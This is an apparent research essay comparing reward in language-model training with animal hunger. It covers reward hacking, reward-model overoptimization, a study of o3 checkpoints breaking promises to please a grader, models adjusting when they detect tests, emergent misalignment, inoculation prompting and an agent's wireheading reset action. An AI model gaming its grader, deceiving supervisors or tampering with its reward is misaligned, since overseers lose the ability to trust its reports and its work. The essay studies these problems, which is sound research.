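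Reward hacking starts because the score does not fully match the goal, so the absence of satiation explains it at most in part. A rat can also learn a trick its experimenter did not intend, such as shaking the feeder until pellets fall out, but it stops when it is full. Ordinary reward training has no equivalent of being full. A limit on reward mainly affects how far the model follows the score once hacking has started.

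### A search agent that learned to look careful

Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that looks things up from one that guesses from memory, so the reward also covered research habits:

reward = F1 + a × grounding − b × searches − c × repeated searches − d × malformed searches

F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the passages the agent retrieved support its answer. The weights a to d are fixed.

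After 500 steps, the agent answered about 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88 percent, but its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen to about 19.9 percent. Training broke down at step 1,302, with answers running past the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

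The recorded figure for step 1,000 is about one search per question, although Verma says the agent had learned to search a lot. That figure makes more sense when each search lowers the score. The agent may have searched once and built an answer from whatever came back, since that can earn grounding points even when the answer is wrong.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how such a habit can spread. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and four earn 0.1 for grounding. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the grounded answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages as when four answers are right and four are wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would be only ±0.05, but the group would still reinforce only grounding.

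Verma's remedy was to make the habits count only when the answer was at least partly right:

reward = F1 + g × (a × grounding − b × searches − c × repeated searches − d × malformed searches)

where g = F1 / (1 + e^−F1). This gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the group above, all eight scores become 0 and the group teaches nothing. (The gate cancels the penalties too, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches now scores the same as a wrong answer after one.)

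Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but it is unclear how much accuracy the gate added. Two tests of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Some of the project's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent comes from tests of that size, it may also be partly noise.

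The gate was probably not what prevented the breakdown, because training also survived in a separate run with the ungated sum, although the agent did worse than with the gate. With the habit terms removed altogether, an agent rewarded for F1 alone began making needless searches, and its training had collapsed by about step 600.

Satiation would not have fixed this agent, because grounding has a maximum and the agent was already close to it. The gate also differs from satiation because it changes what earns the reward. Similarly, an experimenter who makes a lever deliver food only after the rat has pulled a chain changes the rat's task without changing how hungry it is.

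### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The best-known measurements of this problem are from the GPT-3 period. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far a trainer can optimize answers for a reward model's scores before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

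They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no training at all. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, and used its square root, d. For best-of-n selection, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from a starting value of 0, followed

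best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the answers improve at first and β how strongly the improvement later reverses. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n selection gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
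| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here and corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more than that makes the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it successfully predicted the result.

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is 1.00 at a KL of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4, and falls to 0.98 at a KL of 25. At a KL of about 55, the model is no better than when it started.

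Every proxy contains some error, so picking answers with high scores partly picks ones that the proxy overrates. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. This effect makes the gains smaller than they look but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the losses on these curves mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already far too long.

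The proxy's score, which is the reward in these experiments, kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. The reward therefore still influenced the model after it had stopped being a guide to quality. Someone who saw only the gold score might think the learner was becoming satiated.

Later research has found curves of the same general shape but changed the explanation of what determines the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimization therefore also occurs in training that does not maximize an explicit score.

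Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Moving further from the original model helps up to a limit set by the data, beyond which the trainer risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The safe distance grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many would add about 4.6 nats.

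Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this rule that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the preference labels contained no noise. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train one by reinforcement learning. If the rule carries over to training, the point at which more reward becomes harmful depends on how much the reward model has learned, not on the policy's own history of reward.

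### Rewards that level off

Trainers have several ways to keep a model from over-optimizing a flawed score. Some look much like satiation, especially a reward that levels off as it rises.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that a reward should have a maximum, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes the reward model's score for an answer and subtracts its score for a reference answer, written by the model as it was before reward training. It then puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier, which gives a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. An answer that matches the reference gets 0.50, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from five points above the reference to six raises the reward only from 0.993 to 0.998. The first extra point adds about 55 times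 as much reward as the sixth, much as the first pellets of a meal are worth more to a rat than the last.

Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters was trained on about 33,000 examples using PPO. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reward training, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 percent means no change.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate after one pass (%) |
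|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Scores from an average of five reward models | 60.7 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | **70.8** |

Without any treatment, the reward model's score kept rising while the model became nearly useless. Clipping did no better, perhaps because its upper limit depended on the running average and so rose with the scores. A fixed upper limit did reduce hacking in another experiment.

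Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly keeps the model near its best for longer, so the trainer does not have to stop at exactly the right moment. With Llama 3.1, ordinary PPO collapsed between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps, while the sigmoid kept the win rate above 60 percent. The sigmoid made little difference to a Qwen3 model that had not collapsed without it.

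The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid helps PPO largely by steadying its second network, which GRPO lacks. Another possible reason is that GRPO, in its standard form, can undo the sigmoid's flattening when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that four answers score five points above the reference and four score six. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them to 0.004, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages come out at −1 and +1, as they would if the answers had scored zero and one.

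Even where the flattening works, it isn't satiation, because the reward for an answer still doesn't depend on how much reward the model has already received. A hungry rat might also gain less from the sixth pellet in one delivery than from the first, but satiation depends on how much the rat ate before the delivery.

The KL penalty is a better candidate, because the distance it measures is a property of the model's current weights. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's score fell and the win rate rose. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty only made the model settle sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The two findings are compatible, since a model that would otherwise go past the peak does better if it settles before it.

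Stopping early is the crudest of these methods and the easiest to distinguish from satiation. The trainer ends the run, as an experimenter might remove a rat from the chamber, but the reward would work just as well if the run continued.

### Does a trained model want reward?

Reward changes a model during training, but the comparison with hunger also suggests that the model seeks reward, as a deprived animal seeks food. Whether a language model does so in any sense is disputed.

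Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a learner trained with reward need not pursue it. Reward changes the weights so that certain computations become more likely in similar situations, or in Turner's phrase, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Which computations it strengthens depends on what the agent was computing at the time. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, the computations at work are about trash, cans and how to grip things, so training strengthens those. Training doesn't create an interest in reward unless thoughts about reward were already helping to produce the behavior.

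Turner rejects the argument that training should eventually produce agents that aim at high reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, people should mainly care about passing on their genes, since evolution selected for that, but they mostly care about other things. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, and selection alone doesn't determine which of the two the agent will care about.

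Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza. The learned rule is roughly that if the pizza is in front of me, it's mine and I'm hungry, I raise the slice to my mouth. Hunger is one of the rule's conditions, and the person can detect it. A language model in standard training gets no comparable input, because the score goes only to the algorithm that changes the weights. Once a company releases the model and freezes its weights, unrewarded answers don't change those weights. On Turner's view, the model has nothing to be deprived of, and withholding reward only means that it doesn't learn.

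Verma's search agent fits this view. It became more likely to write answers that scored well, and we can explain the recorded behavior without assuming that the agent had any idea of a score. Reward hacking alone is therefore weak evidence that a model wants reward.

But Turner acknowledges not having yet analyzed agents that learn from text before reward training, which leaves a gap in the argument for language models. Unlike a trash-collecting robot, which starts with no information about reward, a language model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. Thoughts about what a grader will score highly can therefore occur early in reward training, and training can strengthen them when they lead to a higher score.

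*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that this happens. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change what it does. A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the grader's rewards differ from the developers' wishes.

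Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of a line in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a line or recognize it as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

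| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These were checkpoints from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In the late checkpoint, the documents about completion barely changed the rate of broken promises, while the documents about honesty reduced it to nearly zero. The late model would give up the task if it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

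The same pattern appeared for trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models' average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Some models also reason openly about graders. In one hand-picked case, a user asked for an odd number, data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the o3 checkpoint chose to follow the grader.

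Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many environments, while a habit suited to one kind of task works only there. This is a reasonable answer to Turner's point about red objects. Training on a single task can't separate reward from whatever accompanies it, but over thousands of varied tasks the grader's approval may be one of the few things that always accompanies reward.

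These results still don't show that a model values reward for its own sake. Turner reserved the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The o3 checkpoint came close to this when it kept its promise and left the task undone, but it may have had other reasons to keep the promise. A model might also please graders to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to another aim, and they don't try to separate the two.

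The most prominent recent discussion of the concern was in three lectures that Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, gave in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, in which Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Part of the worry, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

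In an interview a few days later, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These forecasts don't depend on whether models want reward in itself, because a system that behaves well only where it expects a grader is dangerous either way.

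### Wanting reward and going without it

If Højmark and colleagues are right, it at least makes sense to ask whether a model could be deprived of reward, since it would be aiming at something it may fail to get. But that doesn't mean the aim would get stronger when reward is scarce and weaker when it is plentiful. A reward-seeking model might be like Skinner's miser, who never gets enough money.

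The limited evidence points away from satiation. The late o3 checkpoint had been through more reward training than the earlier one, and it was more sensitive to the grader's preferences. We would expect this from learning. A rat that has found food at the end of many mazes may look for it sooner in the next one, but we can't tell from this how recently it has eaten. The comparison is imperfect because the later checkpoint was also more capable, and there were other differences besides the amount of reward.

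The promise experiment comes closest to passing the behavior test. The invented documents changed what the models did without any new reward, but they did so by changing which action the models expected to be rewarded, like the light over the lever. To look for something like hunger, an experimenter would have to keep the grader's preferences fixed and vary how much reward a model had received, or perhaps how much it believed it had received. The experimenter could then test whether a model given less reward, or led to believe it had received less, was more willing to break a promise for the same approval.

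The sigmoid and the KL penalty differ on the effect test. The sigmoid gives the same answer the same reward at any point in training, but raising an already high score adds less reward. Under a KL penalty, the same reward changes the model by different amounts, depending on how far it already is from the reference model.

The penalty comes close to passing the supply test, because with it reward can lose its net effect and regain it after a period without reward. In the toy case from before, with a penalty coefficient of 1, training settles when the right answer has a probability of 73 percent. At that point the reward still pushes the log-odds up by 0.20 on average, but the penalty pushes them down by the same amount. If the reward is then withheld while training continues, the penalty moves the model back toward the reference model's 50 percent. When the reward returns, the model learns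 from it again, with an average upward push of 0.25 and no opposing push from the penalty.

After a break from the reward, the change in the model's behavior looks like forgetting, although a record of the training updates alone would look like deprivation. The model gives the rewarded answer less often than before the break, whereas a rat that has gone without food works harder for it. The model can learn from the reward again only because it has lost part of what it had learned. The penalty also depends only on the model's distance from the reference model, regardless of how it got there.

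The behavior test also shows why a missing satiation mechanism is only a small part of the trouble with reward hacking. When a rat has had enough, it stops working the feeder. When a model reaches the top of a capped reward by means of a trick, the updates fade and the trick remains, just as a model goes on solving a saturated problem. A cap therefore helps if it takes hold before the trick does. If the trick comes first, the cap preserves it, and the trainer has to change what earns the score, as Verma did. (Trainers can also tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, which changes what it learns from doing so.)

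PPO's second network learns to predict the higher scores that a hack brings, so the same hacked answer soon counts as no better than predicted. Learning continues if the reward has no maximum, because a slightly longer or more flattering answer can always score above the prediction. If the reward is capped, the model eventually has no higher score to reach, as on a problem that it always solves.

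## Instructions that change what a rewarded model learns

When trainers can't stop a model from cheating on its tasks, they can use inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to each training prompt that allows or requests the unwanted behavior, and remove the sentence after training. The grader rewards the same cheating equally with or without the sentence. If adding the sentence still changes how the model behaves after training, the sentence may be a condition that, like hunger, changes the effect of a reward.

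### Permission to cheat

The main evidence from reinforcement learning is a November 2025 study of emergent misalignment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread of bad behavior in models that had learned to hack their rewards in a production training setting.

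The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the grader saw only the answer. In the inoculated runs, the prompt included the added instruction both when the model wrote its answers and when the algorithm changed the weights. The researchers then tested the models without the instruction. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. As a hypothetical example, a model that would misbehave in 20 out of 100 tests without inoculation would misbehave in two to five with it.

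The reduction applies only to the broader misbehavior. *Steering RL Training*, a later comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, points out that the Anthropic study did not examine how much the models still hacked after training or how well they did their tasks.

In one variant, MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts so that hacking was acceptable, and trained a model to imitate the edited episodes. Despite this added permission, the model still became misaligned, especially on tests where it acted as an agent. Safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent remained on some agentic ones.

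*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The same answers under different instructions

Two teams had independently tested the idea in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation without reward, so their results are less direct evidence about reward. But this method let them keep the answers identical and change only the instruction.

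In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they included "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts but not in the test, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They also trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This nearly eliminated misbehavior beyond insecure code, although the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

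The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), covered cheating on coding tests, agreeing with a user's wrong math, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and rude replies on Reddit. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculating instructions, the model was better at writing correct solutions after training than before.

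The wording mattered in both papers. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, did much worse. In the math experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

### Why less carries over

Both teams think that the instruction accounts for the behavior, so there is less pressure for training to change the model's general dispositions. If a model already hacks when asked to, it has little to learn from hacked solutions produced under that request. In support, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that made a model misbehave most before training also tended to protect it best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their experiments.

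A simple calculation shows how this could work with rewards. Suppose the log-odds of hacking is the sum of a general tendency, which is always present, and the effect of the added sentence, which counts only when the sentence is in the prompt. The general tendency starts at −4, a 1.8 percent chance of hacking. Training continues until the model hacks 95 percent of the time, a log-odds of 2.94. When the sentence is present, each update changes both parts equally because the log-odds is their sum.

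| Sentence added during training | Hacking before training, with the sentence | Rise in the general tendency | Hacking after training, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 6.94 | 95% |
| Irrelevant | 1.8% | 3.47 | 37% |
| Permission to hack | 50% | 1.47 | 7% |

In this calculation, permission brings the model closer to the final hacking rate before training starts, so training has less to add, and it absorbs half of what training does add. An irrelevant sentence has only the second effect. In a real model the two parts need not change equally, and the calculation covers hacking but not the misbehavior that spreads from it.

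Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested for that second kind of help in seven experimental setups based on the two October papers. Some irrelevant sentences suppressed what the model had learned, though in the experiment with Spanish and capitals they had the opposite effect. Rewording the inoculating instruction from one example to the next, so that no fixed sentence accompanied the behavior, usually weakened the protection. Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but part of the benefit credited to inoculation probably comes from training with any fixed sentence and later removing it.

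The first kind of help has exceptions too. None of the instructions made the Qwen coding model hack before training, but several still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculating instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted trait before training, perhaps because the untrained models refused harmful requests.

### Later experiments with reinforcement learning

Results from smaller models trained with reward have been mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that checked its answers. It tried this in 0.09 percent of answers before training and succeeded in cheating about 79 percent of the time after 200 steps of GRPO. With inoculation, some runs showed little cheating once the instruction was removed, while others showed almost as much as runs without inoculation.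 The instruction that best prevented cheating also harmed the model's programming the most.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that inoculation brought hacking below 20 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the model's genuine success also fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas penalties for detected hacks let it recover and keep improving. Kohonen argues in a forum post that inoculation is the wrong tool for reducing hacking, because it is meant to stop unwanted behavior from spreading. The two experiments seem to support this, though neither contradicts Anthropic's result.

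Two other experiments did measure the spread. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack under an inoculating instruction scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiments and got the highest average misalignment from an instruction to "please hack". Most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide, and the researchers acknowledge that little can be concluded from the comparison.

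### Worth, signal or meaning

The instruction's effect has three possible explanations. It might change the value of the reward, as hunger changes the value of food. It might be a signal, like the light over the lever, so that the model learns to hack when the instruction is present. Or it might change what the rewarded act means, so that the model learns to follow an unusual request rather than to cheat.

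All three predict little broader misbehavior once the instruction is gone, which is what the Anthropic study measured. They differ in what should happen when an experimenter puts the instruction back:

| Measured after training | Worth | Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, with the instruction | Little | Much | Much |
| Other misbehavior, with the instruction | Little | Much | Little |
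| Other misbehavior, without the instruction | Little | Little | Little |

The worth reading fits the evidence poorly. The unwanted behavior returns at full strength when the instruction is restored, but it would be weak everywhere if the instruction had made the training less effective. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without the instruction, but did so nearly 100 percent of the time when the researchers restored it. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capitals also counts against the worth reading. The same answers taught both habits, so a loss of worth should have weakened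 both, but the instruction about Spanish mainly weakened the Spanish.

This evidence comes from imitation, so it concerns the value of examples more than the value of rewards. In *Steering RL Training*, however, models in all but one of the inoculated runs came to hack more often than they solved problems correctly while the instruction was in place, so rewarding hacking evidently still reinforced it.

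There is much more evidence for the signal reading. Sentences that resemble the instruction can bring the behavior back, even if they mean the opposite. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so in some of the models in the Hitler experiment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts restore a suppressed behavior more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had during inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training, using an invented label. It found that the label raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and that a negated version of the instruction often had the same kind of effect.

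Africa and Holmes made practical use of this by inoculating models with a new token that users can't type, then removing the token before deployment. After ordinary inoculation against reckless sports advice with an English instruction, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when a user typed that instruction. With the new token, the figure was 0.1 percent. They conclude that the method hides the behavior rather than deleting it. The method failed on flattery and harassment. In two other models, an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of the behavior.

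But irrelevant instructions generally protected less, which the meaning reading explains more naturally, since a pure signal would work equally well whatever it meant. Dubiński and colleagues in effect tested the meaning reading by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia under an instruction that also required truthful and helpful answers to everything else. If the model had learned only to comply, it should have behaved well on other questions when the instruction was restored. Instead, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. So the instruction also acted as a signal for misbehavior that it did not request.

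Written reasoning reduced this effect. Researchers trained a DeepSeek model on another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them. With the instruction restored, it gave misaligned answers 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning presumably presented the wrong answers as something the user wanted. This may help explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic, where the models reasoned throughout, and why permission added afterward did not.

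*Shallow Beliefs* tested whether changing what reward hacking means to a model, without giving it an instruction, prevents emergent misalignment. The researchers trained a model on invented documents until it believed that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model defended this view in debate and judged its own hacks more favorably, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment, as it should have if a changed meaning were enough. However, a model may state a belief that plays no part in its reasoning while it writes code.

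In supervised fine-tuning, the instruction works at least partly as a signal, and its meaning affects how well it works. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, it is still unclear whether the instruction works as a signal or through its meaning, because the reported tests left it out. The most useful next experiment would include the instruction in the test and give the model a chance to commit unrelated misconduct, such as sabotaging a colleague's work. Frequent sabotage would favor the view that the instruction works as a signal, while rare sabotage alongside frequent hacking would favor the view that it works through its meaning.

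### More cheating now, less later

Instructions pass the effect test, although most of the experiments don't match its wording exactly. The supervised experiments used identical answers but no rewards. Anthropic's experiments used rewards, but the models wrote their own answers, and permission to misbehave may have changed those answers. Recontextualization, a method developed by Azarbal and colleagues, matches the test more closely. The model writes its answers under an instruction that discourages misbehavior, and the algorithm then updates the weights as if the prompt had permitted it. The answers are the same as they would be without the change of prompt. Wichers and colleagues report that the method can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

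Instructions clearly fail the supply test. An instruction has its effect whether the model has received a lot of reward or none, and the trainer ends that effect by deleting the instruction.

On the behavior test, permission makes many models misbehave more before any training. But after training with permission, models hack less once the instruction is removed than they would have if trained without it. Wichers and colleagues' correlations suggest that the more an instruction increases hacking at first, the less hacking tends to remain after the instruction is removed. An establishing operation such as a fast should instead increase both the immediate behavior and the amount that remains later, and an abolishing operation should reduce both.

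Expectation probably explains a good deal, but there are two kinds. Tan and colleagues' explanation concerns how surprising the answer is, whereas prediction error concerns how surprising the reward is. Reinforcement learning can involve both. If permission raises the number of successful hacks in a group of eight from one to four, and the other answers fail, GRPO reduces each hack's advantage from +2.65 to +1. Recontextualization could separate the two kinds, because the algorithm can calculate the advantages before the instruction changes. Any difference in learning would then have to come from the new prompt, including how likely the answer is under it, rather than from the expected reward.

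## An artificial agent given needs that can be satisfied

Ordinary reward training has no quantity that falls when the learner gets a reward and rises again when it goes without, but a programmer can add one. The usual design is homeostatic reinforcement learning, named after homeostasis, the process that keeps a body's temperature, water and blood sugar near steady levels. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed it as a theory of how animals learn. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the theory, suggests that it could also guide the design of AI and autonomous robots.

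### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's condition as a list of quantities, each with a set point, the level at which it should stay. The drive is the overall distance from the set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here hᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity, h*ᵢ is its set point, K is what the outcome adds to each quantity, and m and n determine the shape of the drive. This account of drive brings back the inner tension that Skinner distrusted, but it isn't circular in the way he complained about, because an experimenter can measure an animal's glucose before seeing whether it eats.

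With m = 1 and n = 2, the drive is the sum of the squared distances. Call each distance a need, and suppose that an animal has only one. A helping of food that adds 0.1 then has these effects:

| Need before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The same food gives nine times as much reward at a need of 0.5 as at 0.1. If an animal is already at its set point, eating the food pushes it past that point, so the food becomes a punishment.

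Keramati and Gutkin also want thirst to make food less rewarding, as it seems to in animals. A sum of squares can't do this, because each need contributes to it separately. Taking the square root of a sum of fourth powers (n = 4, m = 2) produces the effect. Reducing hunger from 0.5 to 0.4 then gives a reward of 0.09 if the animal needs nothing else, but only 0.018 if it also has a thirst of 1.

An ordinary learning algorithm then compares this reward with the one it expected. Hunger would therefore affect learning itself, an effect Cherpas doubted anyone had demonstrated. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* predicts that how much a learner gains from an action that brings a nutrient should depend on its appetite for that nutrient. Keramati and Gutkin's own evidence is less direct, because it measures how hard rats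 will work rather than how much they learn from each pellet. They cite experiments in which each pellet requires more presses than the last, and hungrier rats hold out longer before they quit.

One of their simulations is also compatible with the opposite view. It reproduces a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. When the water arrived in the mouth, pecking rose and then fell. When a tube carried it straight to the stomach, the animals never took up pecking, although water by either route satisfied their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how much relief is coming, and that this estimate acts as the reward. Their simulated animal learned how much water each key delivered, then calculated the value of that water from its current thirst. Thirst therefore changes how much it pecks without changing what it has learned about the key,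 which would fit Skinner's findings on hunger. The theory fits either view, depending on whether the learner stores an action's value or the action's outcome.

### Three needs and a reset action

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Chase Metoyer built needs of this kind into agents in grid worlds. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Each saw a 7-by-7 patch of squares, chose among seven actions, and learned by PPO over 2 million steps.

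In the first task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent received a reward close to 1 for finishing quickly and 0.1 for finishing at the time limit.

The agent also had needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, started every episode at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step (1/160 in most runs). Seeing a new view reduced the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key reduced the need to grasp to 0, and unlocking the door did the same for the need to open. The drive was the sum of the three squared needs. The agent's reward was the decrease in the drive, so it was negative when the drive grew. The agent received the three needs as input along with its view.

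In half of the comparison, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero. An agent that uses this action is wireheading, which means tampering with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

The rewards for relief have a strict limit. Over an episode of T steps they add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

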